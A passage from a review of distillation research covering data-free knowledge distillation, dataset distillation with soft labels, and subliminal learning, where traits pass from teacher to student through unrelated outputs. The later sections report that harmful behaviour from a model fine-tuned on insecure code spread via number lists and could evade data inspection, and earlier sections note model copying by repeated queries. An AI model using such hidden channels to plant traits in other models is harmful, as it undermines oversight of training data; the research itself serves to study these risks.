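On CIFAR-10, a student trained on 40,000 such images reached 87.97% accuracy, compared with 94.28% for distillation on real images. Increasing the number to 200,000 raised accuracy to 91.32%. A smaller pair of networks reached 78.41%, above the 69.56% that Nayak and colleagues had achieved with full access to a similar teacher. The smaller pair required about 200 million queries, or 5,000 for each image in the transfer set, which the owner of an online service would probably notice. The method has so far worked only on small images in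 ten classes.

Some services return only the most likely answer. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2026) addresses this case by first training an intermediate "primer" student, which makes it possible to distil with full probabilities.

### When the teacher writes the text

A language model can write new training inputs directly, so there is no need to optimise noise. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation*, describe the usual procedure. An engineer collects seed examples $d_1, \dots, d_n$, puts each one in a prompt and has the teacher write $J_i$ new examples from it:

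$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{syn}} = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \{\hat{d}_{i,j} = T(d_i) : j = 1, \dots, J_i\}.$$

The student then trains on the new text. This works even if the two models divide text into different tokens, a difference that makes it awkward to match their probabilities. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on text written by an OpenAI model, and DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

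He and colleagues add a curriculum. The teacher divides a subject such as mathematics into small topics, and both models answer test questions on each. The gap on a topic is the teacher's score minus the student's, divided by the teacher's. A topic counts as a weakness if the gap exceeds 0.3. For example, if the teacher scores 80% and the student 50%, the gap is 0.375. The teacher writes material for the most important weaknesses, starting with topics that others depend on. The student moves on once it reaches 90% of the teacher's score. On DollyEval, a test of following instructions, students with less than a tenth of the teacher's parameters retained 94.7% of the teacher's performance.

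The seed examples bring data back into the process. He and colleagues assume a small set that covers the whole subject, and they use part of it to prompt the teacher and part to test both models. An engineer could avoid seed examples by asking the teacher only for "a hundred questions about long division". That prompt would still reflect a person's knowledge of what the student should learn, and someone would need reliable answers to check whether the method had worked.

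Language-model students also start with far more knowledge than the image students, because they are normally trained on a large amount of real text before distillation. A better score could mean that the teacher's text taught them something new or that it brought out an ability they already had. The image experiments are therefore better evidence that a teacher can pass on knowledge the student lacks.

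### Would a few real images do better?

In *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue that data-free distillation is not very practical for making models smaller, because people who do this usually have some data for checking the smaller model and could train on part of it. With 2,000 real images from CIFAR-10, their method trained a half-size student to 76.97% accuracy. The best data-free method in their comparison reached 73.91%.

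Ordinary distillation on the same 2,000 real images, however, gave only 59.77%. The rest of the improvement came from 40,000 synthetic images, made by a generator that had learned from the real ones. The comparison is also out of date, because Mukherjee and colleagues reached a slightly higher 78.41% without real images, even though their teacher was less accurate.

A more serious problem for data-free methods is that unrelated photographs can train a student better than invented images. In Yin and colleagues' own experiments, ImageNet students trained for equally long reached 68.0% accuracy with 140,000 invented images and 72.3% with 127,000 photographs from an unrelated collection. Everyday photographs are easy to get, so there is often little reason to invent images for a general image classifier.

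Micaelli and Storkey give four reasons why the original data may be unavailable: it is private, commercially valuable, too large to share or no longer in existence. They add that withheld data, such as medical images, tends to be hard to replace. A pneumonia classifier, for example, might learn little from photographs of everyday objects. This is a good argument for specialised models, but these methods have mostly been tested on standard public datasets, where substitutes are plentiful. Privacy is also a weaker argument for DeepInversion than it may seem, because the method is designed to make images that resemble the training data.

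Checking the student requires real data, as Vo and colleagues rightly say. Mukherjee and colleagues tested their student on the real test images after every round of training and reported its best score, which they describe as standard practice. An engineer with no real images could not choose the best version this way. Micaelli and Storkey partly avoided the problem by choosing their settings on CIFAR-10 and using them unchanged on photographs of house numbers. The student reached 94.06% there, compared with 95.88% for distillation on the full real dataset.

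### How far these methods are data-free

The image methods are data-free in the first sense because the student never trains on the teacher's original data. DeepInversion only narrowly qualifies, because the stored statistics summarize that data. Most of the image methods are also data-free in the second sense during distillation, since they use no real images from any source. Teacher-written text is data-free in the second sense only if the seeds are also artificial.

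None of them meets the third or fourth sense. The student trains on at least a thousand artificial examples, and usually many more, each paired with the teacher's outputs. These experiments show that a trained network contains enough information to teach a new network to recognise things it has never seen in a real image. But the information still reaches the student through examples, and the concepts in the teacher's hidden states only help determine what those examples look like.

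## Dataset distillation, and how it compares with distilling a model

Dataset distillation also trains networks on synthetic images, but it aims to use far fewer of them than the methods in the previous section. It compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples, often 10 or 50 per class, for training new networks. Tongzhou Wang and colleagues proposed the task in 2018. ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs per class, so 10 images per class would be less than 1% of the original number.

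A set this small takes little storage and is quick to train on. The survey *Dataset Distillation* (2023) also describes uses in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and needs to revisit the earlier ones, and in federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

The evidence comes from training experiments, nearly all on image classifiers. Since 2024, several teams have repeated earlier experiments under more controlled conditions and found that much of the apparent success comes from a teacher's soft labels, and comparatively little from the synthetic images.

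### One training problem inside another

If $D$ is the real dataset and $S$ the synthetic one, the task is to find

$$\min_{S}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(S);\, D\big), \qquad \text{where}\quad \theta(S) = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, S).$$

The inner problem, on the right, is to train a network on $S$, which gives its weights, $\theta(S)$. The outer problem is to change the synthetic images to reduce that network's loss on the real data.

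For a very simple model, one synthetic example can replace the whole dataset. If fitting a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, to 10,000 real points gives a slope of 2, then fitting it to the single synthetic point (1, 2) gives the same slope. But a neural network has millions of weights, and no formula gives the weights that a set of images will produce. An engineer would have to train the network on $S$, trace how each pixel affected every training step, adjust the pixels and start again. Abbasi, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation*, point out that this takes too much computing and memory for large networks, so researchers use easier objectives.

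Gradient matching considers one training step at a time. The gradient of the loss determines how that step changes each weight, so the method looks for synthetic images that give nearly the same gradient as the real ones:

$$\min_S \sum_t d\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; S),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; D)\big),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two gradients are. Small errors can add up over many steps. Trajectory matching therefore compares longer stretches of training. An engineer first trains a network on the real data and saves its weights $\theta^*$ along the way. A second network starts from the saved weights $\theta^*_t$, trains for $N$ steps on the synthetic images and ends at $\hat\theta_{t+N}$. The loss compares this with the weights that the first network had after $M$ steps on real data:

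$$\frac{\lVert \hat\theta_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+M} \rVert^2}.$$

The loss is 0 if both networks reach the same weights, and 1 if training on the synthetic images leaves the second network as far from the first network's final weights as it was at the start.

Distribution matching avoids this repeated training. It passes real and synthetic images of the same class through a network $\psi$ and makes their average hidden states agree:

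$$\min_S \Big\lVert \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \psi(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \psi(x) \Big\rVert^2.$$

This is much cheaper, but the early versions performed poorly on large datasets.

At the scale of ImageNet, most researchers use decoupled methods, which separate making the images from training the student. The best known, SRe2L ("squeeze, recover and relabel"), trains a teacher on the full dataset, reconstructs images from the teacher by minimising the DeepInversion loss, and uses the teacher to give those images soft labels. RDED instead cuts out the patches of real photographs that a classifier recognises most confidently and stitches them into collages.

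Other methods generate the images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *IMS3* that a diffusion model learns to produce typical images, whereas a classifier also needs unusual ones near the border between two classes.

### How the images get their labels

To evaluate a small dataset, researchers train a new network on it and measure accuracy on real test images. The accuracy depends heavily on the type of label. With hard labels, each image has only its class name. With fixed soft labels, a teacher trained on the full dataset gives each image one set of probabilities before training starts. Under full teacher supervision, the teacher gives a new soft label to every randomly cropped or altered version of the image. Training often lasts 300 passes, so each image gets 300 soft labels. Most work at ImageNet scale uses full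 teacher supervision, although this amounts to ordinary knowledge distillation with very few images.

Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, tested how much the synthetic images contributed. They replaced SRe2L's images with randomly chosen training photographs and kept the same labelling procedure. With 10 images per class, a ResNet-18 student (a standard 18-layer image network) reached 25.8% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on the random photographs and 21.3% when trained on SRe2L's images. With 50 per class, the scores were 54.3% and 46.8%. SRe2L did better only with a single image per class, where both scores were below 3%.

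The labels made a much larger difference. Training on ten random photographs per class gave 3.9% accuracy with hard labels and 23.9% with just one soft label per photograph.

For very small datasets, a teacher whose training had stopped early gave more useful labels than the most accurate teacher. In an example from Qin and colleagues, the teacher that worked best with one image per class ranked "bison" first for a photograph of a German shepherd, with a probability of only 2%. The top class is wrong, but the label spreads the probability over many classes, and ranking other large brown animals near the top may still be informative when the student has almost nothing else to learn from.

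### Random and selected photographs as baselines

*Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared five large-scale methods with real photographs under all three kinds of labelling, training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet each time. The table gives accuracies with 50 images per class. DWA follows the style of SRe2L but aims for more varied images, and Minimax and D4M use diffusion models. EL2N selects real photographs of suitable difficulty, judged by how far a network's probabilities are from the correct label during training.

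| Training images | Hard labels | One soft label per image | Full teacher supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 28.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| Photographs selected by EL2N | 38.1% | 48.8% | 59.2% |
| SRe2L | 9.8% | 27.6% | 52.6% |
| DWA | 8.3% | 28.4% | 53.3% |
| Minimax | 19.6% | 40.3% | 57.8% |
| D4M | 21.6% | 44.3% | 58.1% |
| RDED | 38.5% | 38.8% | 54.4% |

With hard labels, RDED was the only one of the five methods that reliably beat random photographs. Its images are collages of real photographs, so this result is only weak evidence in favor of synthetic images. Selecting photographs by EL2N score worked about as well as RDED at this size, and better with 100 images per class.

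Soft labels brought the scores closer together. The gap between the best and worst distilled sets was 30 percentage points with hard labels but less than 6 under full teacher supervision. With full supervision, the distilled sets beat random photographs only at the smallest size tested, 10 images per class, where all five methods did so by 2 to 5 points.

Under full supervision, the amount of compute mattered far more than the choice of images. Once a set had 50 to 100 random photographs per class, larger or better-chosen sets gave almost no improvement at the same amount of compute. Dey and colleagues add that the images still have to look like real ones, so random noise would not work.

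An earlier comparison, *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025), also found that random photographs with soft labels beat every decoupled method tested on ImageNet. Minimax beat random photographs on most datasets with hard labels in that comparison, but was well behind them with 50 images per class in Dey and colleagues' experiments. Training details probably explain some of this disagreement. Even the simplest baseline, a ResNet-18 trained on 50 random photographs per class with hard labels, scored 20.4% in Qin and colleagues' study and 28.5% in Dey and colleagues', so scores are comparable only within a study.

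Random photographs are a weak baseline, because an engineer with access to the full dataset can choose good ones. Researchers call such a selection a coreset. Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, compared seven recent distillation methods with random photographs and three kinds of coreset. The most successful kind used the area under the margin (AUM). If $z_j^t$ is a network's logit for class $j$ after pass $t$, the score of an image $x$ from class $y$ is

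$$\mathrm{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^t - \max_{j \neq y} z_j^t\Big).$$

An image scores high if the network recognised it easily throughout training. A very low score often means the image is confusing or mislabelled. The researchers discarded the hardest images in each class, then sampled evenly across the remaining levels of difficulty.

A ResNet-18 trained with hard labels on the AUM coreset of ImageNet reached 18.9% accuracy with 10 images per class and 43.5% with 50. ManifoldGD, a diffusion method, produced the best distilled sets, which gave 15.6% and 39.3%. Random photographs gave 9.3% and 39.2%, so with 50 images per class the best of the seven distillation methods did about as well as random selection. Making ManifoldGD's larger set took about 52 hours, not counting training its image generator, while AUM selection took 6 hours.

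The advantage of AUM at 10 images per class depends on how many hard images Mittal and colleagues discarded. Accuracy was 10.1% when they discarded 10% of them and 18.4% when they discarded 90%. They chose the cutoff by comparing accuracies under the same hard-label procedure, which may have favoured the coreset. At 50 images per class, AUM beat ManifoldGD at every cutoff they tried, so that result is more reliable. Selecting images by AUM also requires a network trained on the full dataset, so it too relies on prior knowledge.

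### Where distilled images still help

Dataset distillation has succeeded most clearly with small images and very few examples. Qin and colleagues compared Ra-BPTT, which works on the nested problem directly and learns the images and soft labels together, with their baseline of random photographs given a teacher's soft labels. On CIFAR-10 with one image per class, or ten in total, training on Ra-BPTT's images gave 53.2% accuracy, compared with 21.1% for the baseline. With 50 images per class, the figures were 75.3% and 62.1%.

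Dey and colleagues found a similar advantage for trajectory matching on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. With hard labels and 10 images per class, a small network reached 20.1% accuracy when trained on the synthetic images and 6.9% when trained on random photographs. With one soft label per image from a teacher, it reached 26.1% on both. Trajectory matching also failed on a larger network, a ResNet-18. The loss stayed at about 0.999 for every training set they tried, even though the sets led to different accuracies. The synthetic images moved the network almost no distance towards the target weights, so the loss was not useful for improving the images.

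Mittal and colleagues found one case in favour of distillation on ImageNette, a subset of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. With 10 images per class and hard labels, a ResNet-18 trained on ManifoldGD's images reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for the best coreset. With 50 images per class, the coreset did better, reaching 81.7% compared with ManifoldGD's 77.2%.

The most recent attempt to improve the images themselves is by Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Distillation via Drifting*. Their method is a form of distribution matching that does not use a classifier. It pulls the hidden state of each synthetic image towards those of real images in its class and pushes it away from those of the other synthetic images. If $x$ is the hidden state of a synthetic image, the combined force is

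$$V(x) = \sum_{y \in D} a_y\,(y - x) \;-\; \sum_{x' \in S,\; x' \neq x} b_{x'}\,(x' - x),$$

where the weights $a$ and $b$ each add up to 1 and are larger for nearer images. The pull makes the images realistic, and the push keeps them from all looking alike. The method applies these forces to ten random crops of each image at once, so that a single picture can cover several kinds of real example. Without random crops, accuracy fell to 0.2%.

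The hidden states came from large vision networks trained without labels. With hard labels and 10 images per class on ImageNet, the best version reached 28.9% accuracy, compared with 22.1% for RDED. With 50 per class, the accuracies were 41.1% and 33.8%. Under full teacher supervision, its lead over RDED at 50 per class shrank to 2 points, which agrees with Dey and colleagues' finding that soft labels hide differences between images.

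These are substantial improvements over earlier distillation methods, but the ImageNet comparison does not include random photographs or coresets. Well-chosen photographs would probably be hard to beat at 50 images per class, based on an indirect comparison. ManifoldGD scored 43.8% in the same hard-label test at that size, ahead of the new method, and an AUM coreset beat ManifoldGD by 4 points in Mittal and colleagues' experiments. With 10 images per class, the new method was slightly ahead of ManifoldGD.

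A coreset consists of real records, which is a disadvantage that accuracy doesn't measure. A hospital that cannot release its scans cannot release even 50 per diagnosis. Cazenavette and colleagues' method can start from random noise instead of RDED's collages, which lowered accuracy only from 28.9% to 27.0% with 10 images per class. As with DeepInversion, however, synthetic images that imitate real ones do not guarantee privacy.

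### The size of the labels

Soft labels also undermine the claim that a distilled dataset is small. Ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 10,000 images. If the student trains for 300 passes and each soft label has 1,000 probabilities stored in two bytes each, the labels take up

$$10{,}000 \times 300 \times 1{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 6 \text{ GB}.$$

The uncompressed images, at 224 by 224 pixels with three bytes per pixel, take up only about 1.5 GB. Hard labels for all of them would fit in 20 kilobytes. Compression makes the images even smaller relative to their soft labels. *Hard Labels In!* (Cui, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 750 MB of distilled images came with 28.33 GB of soft labels.

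The labels are even larger than the network that produced them. A ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, which take up 47 MB at four bytes each. Sending the teacher and letting the recipient compute the labels would transfer far less data. Stored labels make sense mainly when the owner doesn't want to share the teacher. Abbasi and colleagues suggest, for example, that one company could send compressed soft labels to another instead of giving it access to a large language model.

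Their method replaces each soft label with a short list of entries from a learned codebook. With 10 RDED images per class, making the labels 40 times smaller lowered accuracy from 39.3% to 36.3%. For a language dataset of about 1.2 million tokens, the method reduced the soft labels from 112 GB to 200 MB. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on these compressed labels scored 28.2 on an instruction-following test, compared with 26.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. For a much smaller student, the scores were almost equal, at 23.5 and 23.3.

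Cui and colleagues store fewer soft labels and use hard labels to make up for the loss. Each soft label describes one crop of an image, and part of a cat can look like a rabbit. Such errors average out over hundreds of crops, but with only a few they can mislead the student. The researchers trained first on soft labels, then on hard ones, and finally on soft ones again. With 50 images per class and 285 MB of soft labels, this raised accuracy from 34.8% to 42.7%. In a smaller test, accuracy was 35.6% with the full sequence but 14.2% without the final soft-label stage.

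### Comparing the two kinds of distillation

| | Knowledge distillation | Dataset distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What is compressed | A trained network, usually into a smaller one | A training set, into a few examples |
| What is sent | The teacher's outputs on a set of inputs, or access to the teacher | The few examples with their labels |
| What the student needs | Inputs, and the teacher's outputs for them | Only the small dataset, which may include stored teacher outputs |
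| Whether it works across architectures | Often, but an unsuitable teacher can ruin the result | Often, though some methods cannot make useful images with large networks |
| Where the knowledge resides | In the teacher's mapping from inputs to outputs | In the examples if the labels are hard, and largely in the labels if they are soft |

Neither kind of distillation requires the student to have the same design as the network behind its training material. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on 10 random photographs per class reached 22.9% accuracy with soft labels from the larger ResNet-50, and 23.9% with labels from another ResNet-18. Distilled images can also work for students of different designs. A ResNet-50 trained on ManifoldGD's 50 images per class with hard labels reached 44.4% accuracy, 5 points more than a ResNet-18. But *CaO2* (2025) reports a case in which a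 ResNet-50 student trained with a ResNet-18's soft labels reached 1.0% accuracy on 100 classes, which is no better than guessing.

Soft labels are also less reliable on images unlike those the teacher trained on. *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026) tracked images as optimisation changed them from real photographs into distilled ones. Relabelling them with a teacher helped mainly at the beginning, while they still resembled photographs. Later, it had little effect or lowered accuracy.

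Making a distilled dataset normally requires the whole original dataset, so it is not data-free. Training a student on the distilled dataset later can be data-free in the first sense if the images are fully synthetic, but not if they are RDED's collages. If the labels are soft, this training still relies on teacher outputs.

The accuracy of a student trained on 50 images per class, with 300 soft labels per image, is mostly evidence that a teacher can pass on a great deal through its answers to a few ordinary inputs, and only weak evidence that a few synthetic images can hold the knowledge in a large dataset. Dey and colleagues therefore suggest that someone trying to steal a model may be able to copy most of its ability by querying it repeatedly with only a small collection of images.

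## Training on outputs unrelated to what is learned

A student can also acquire a skill or preference from teacher outputs that have no apparent connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They used a language model that favoured owls to generate lists of numbers. After training on these lists, another copy of the model named owls as its favourite animal far more often.

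The evidence comes from controlled training experiments and a theorem about a single small training step. In nearly all the experiments that worked, the teacher and student started from the same weights.

### Learning digits from noise

The simplest experiment uses a small network that classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST. Besides its ten digit outputs, the network has some extra outputs that stand for nothing. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, call them ghost outputs. Both kinds of output depend on the same hidden layers. The procedure is:

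1. Create a network with random weights and copy it, so that the teacher and student are identical.
2. Train the teacher on labelled digits, using only its digit outputs. The ghost outputs have no targets, but they change anyway because the hidden layers change.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise.

The student never receives a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. Li and colleagues then tested it on real digits, where guessing would give about 10% accuracy:

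| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same start, training only the hidden layers | 73.11% |
| Same start, training only the ghost outputs' own weights | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |

The student learned only when it shared the teacher's starting weights, and it learned almost everything through the hidden layers. Unlike the owl preference, the skill the student learned was new to it.

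Accuracy also depends on the number of ghost outputs. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) used only three and reported an average accuracy of 55.28% over 100 runs, with a range of 26.31% to 76.04%. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply between one and ten ghost outputs and levelled off at about 83%. They also found that noise worked better than real digit images. They suggest that noise activates a wider range of the network's features, so the ghost outputs carry more information about how the teacher's weights have changed.

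### Why the starting weights matter

In a simple example, a network has one shared weight $w$, a digit output $aw$ and a ghost output $bw$, where $a$ and $b$ stay fixed. At the start, all three numbers are 1. Training on digits raises the teacher's $w$ to 2, which also raises its ghost output to 2. A student with the same $a$ and $b$ can match that ghost output only by raising its own $w$ to 2, so its digit output also matches the teacher's. But if the student had started with $b = -1$, it would have to set $w$ to −2, and its digit output would be −2 instead of 2.

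Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for one small training step. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\mathcal{L}_T$ the teacher's loss on digits. The direction that lowers this loss fastest is $d = -\nabla \mathcal{L}_T(\theta_0)$, so a small step takes the teacher to

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon d.$$

For a noise image $x$, let $J(x)$ be the table of how fast each ghost output changes with each weight. The teacher's step changes its ghost outputs by about $\varepsilon J(x)d$. The student, still at $\theta_0$, now takes a step to reduce half the squared difference between its ghost outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate $\alpha$, its weights change by about

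$$\Delta\theta_S = \alpha\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\, d,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over noise images. To see whether this helps with digits, compare the student's step with the teacher's direction:

$$d \cdot \Delta\theta_S = \alpha\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x \lVert J(x)\,d \rVert^2 \;\geq\; 0.$$

Because an average of squares cannot be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher's, and the loss on digits changes by about $-d \cdot \Delta\theta_S$, which is zero or less. This change is zero only if the teacher's step left the ghost outputs unchanged on all the noise images, which do not have to resemble digits.

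If the two networks start from different weights, the student's table $J$ differs from the teacher's, so the square disappears. Most of the student's step also goes toward matching the random outputs that the teacher had before it learned anything about digits.

### From one step to many

The theorem applies only to one sufficiently small step from the shared starting weights, and it gives the direction of the student's improvement but not its size. In practice, both networks take many steps, and $J$ changes as their weights move. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions.

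Kitkana and Arora checked whether the argument holds over a full training run. At each step, they compared the direction that would most improve the student's match to the ghost outputs with the direction that would most improve its digit classification. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. They repeated the training with the part of each step that pointed towards better digit classification removed. The student matched the ghost outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell from 55.28% to 10.14%. This is strong evidence that the small overlap caused the learning.

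The effect weakens when the teacher moves too far from the starting weights. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) included ordinary neural networks for comparison and varied how far the teacher's weights moved during training. The student's accuracy rose at first as the teacher learned more, then fell as the teacher's weights moved too far for the local argument to apply.

Zhang and Chen also replaced the ghost outputs with ordinary ones. The teacher and student started from a network that could classify both digits and clothing. They trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained the student to match only the teacher's digit outputs on real digit images. Small convolutional networks passed on almost none of the confusion. In a very narrow fully connected network, the student confused the two classes 0.41 times as often as the teacher, and wider networks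 passed on less. Sharing a starting point is therefore not enough if the outputs contain little information about what the teacher learned, and ghost outputs on noise are an unusually favourable case.

### From number lists to favourite animals

For the main language-model experiment, Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. They gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded improperly formatted answers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, without the owl prompt, on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, this copy named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on lists from a teacher without the prompt caused no similar change.

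The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code, and harmful traits transferred as well as harmless preferences. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A student trained on number lists from this model gave such answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Inspecting training data for harmful content may therefore not be enough to keep a trait from spreading.

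The theorem does not directly explain the owl result, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so there is no step $\varepsilon d$ for the student to follow. Cloud and colleagues got similar results with teachers they had fine-tuned to prefer an animal, which is closer to the theorem's conditions.

### Adapter size, system prompts and optimisers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the details of fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, using LoRA adapters of different ranks. They trained the student on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model by name. For the test, they either kept this prompt or left it empty. The table shows how often the trained student mentioned wolves.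 The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers.

| Adapter rank | "Wolf" with the default prompt | "Wolf" with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

At rank 512, the figure with the default prompt was 10.3%, close to the starting level. The effect thus rose and then fell as rank increased, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a student with more trainable parameters can learn the patterns in the numbers directly, whereas with a small adapter it may be easier to imitate them by shifting the whole model towards wolves. Nief and colleagues suggest something like this but have not established it.

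The best rank also varies. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, where it reached 39.0%, and dolphins showed no effect at any rank. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the system prompt, for both training and testing, raised the highest figure for wolves to 75.8% but eliminated the effect for cats.

To find out why the prompt mattered, the researchers switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt produced most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching it on at every other token produced very little. The student had apparently learned to express the preference when familiar text was present.

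The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that language models picked up the preference with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even when both reached a similarly low training loss. SGD changes weights in proportion to their gradients, so a few adapter weights with very large gradients dominated training. Adam, an adaptive optimiser, scales each weight's changes according to the size of its recent gradients, which let a weak but consistent signal accumulate in the other weights.

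Nief and colleagues, however, found that SGD worked about as well as an Adam-type optimiser on Qwen2.5-7B. Blank and colleagues could not replicate a result of this kind, so the role of the optimiser remains unsettled.

### The steering-vector explanation

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. They measured how the trait prompt changed the teacher's hidden states $h$, compared with a neutral prompt, and how fine-tuning changed the student's:

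$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a request for numbers, and the original model is the one that both teacher and student started from. During training, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's. For students trained on ordinary number lists, the similarity to the teacher's vector stayed at about 0.1.

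Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model's hidden states made it express the preference without any fine-tuning. Undoing the student's change along this vector removed more than half of the effect. Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote the lists almost entirely stopped students from learning its preference, even though the teacher still had its system prompt. Lists from a teacher with the vector but no trait prompt passed on the preference.

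This could explain how training on numbers transfers a preference for cats. Adding a "cat" vector makes the model talk more about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. A student that learns to reproduce these number patterns by acquiring a similar vector also acquires the preference. This explanation also helps predict which traits will transfer. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, the teacher's vector did not steer Qwen2.5-7B towards the animal, and students did not learn to prefer it.

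*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar constant shift in models that process both text and images. When a student that had learned an animal preference from number lists was used to interpret text prompts for an image generator, the generator drew the animal more often. Colours and styles did not carry over in this way.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) disputes part of the steering account. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students imitated a steering vector when the teacher's preference came from one, but not when it came from a system prompt. The choice of vector may explain some of this conflict. Hadley and Gultepe made theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the trait prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train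 a steering vector directly on lists from prompted teachers, and this failed too. Blank and colleagues accept that a single vector does not explain the whole effect.

### A fragile artefact or a general property?

Cloud and colleagues present subliminal learning as a general property of neural networks, while Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artefact of LoRA. The two sides rely on partly different experiments:

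| | "General property" | "Fragile artefact" |
|---|---|---|
| Main language models | GPT-4.1 models and GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B |
| Fine-tuning method | OpenAI's service, which does not disclose its method | Adapters of rank 1 to 512, and full fine-tuning |
| Traits | Animals, trees and harmful answers | Mostly animals, with some trees and bands |
| Other evidence | The theorem and the MNIST experiments | Tests of different prompts and individual tokens |

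LoRA is not always necessary, because the MNIST students learned without it. Nief and colleagues have a stronger case for language models. Blank and colleagues also found no effect under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo models, and Cloud and colleagues themselves got inconsistent results with open-weight models. These results are compatible with the theorem, because the improvement it guarantees can be too small to notice.

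Failures to find subliminal learning are inconclusive. Nief and colleagues saw almost none in Llama 3.1 8B, but Hadley and Gultepe, with three times as many examples and tuned training settings, got students of the same model to name the target animal almost every time. Subliminal learning is probably a general tendency whose strength depends heavily on how the student is trained.

### Shared weights and shared concepts

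A shared concept is not enough for number lists from one model to reliably influence another. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B both have a concept of a cat, but Cloud and colleagues found that number lists did not reliably transfer animal preferences between them, even preferences that each model could pass on to its own copies. The only clear exception among the pairs they tested was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

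Hadley and Gultepe tested more directly whether the signal depends on meaning. They added random noise to a model's weights, then copied the model to make the teacher and student. If the number patterns came from meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, presumably because the teacher and student had exactly the same noise.

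The student and teacher do not need identical starting weights. Cloud and colleagues first trained an MNIST student with different starting weights to match the untrained teacher's ghost outputs. The student then reached about 37% accuracy on digits through ordinary ghost-output training, and its architecture made little difference. This method requires access to the teacher before it was trained, which outsiders seldom have. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a finding by Draganov and colleagues that traits can pass between different models if the teacher answers questions on a broad range of subjects. The meaning of the answers may contribute to this transfer.

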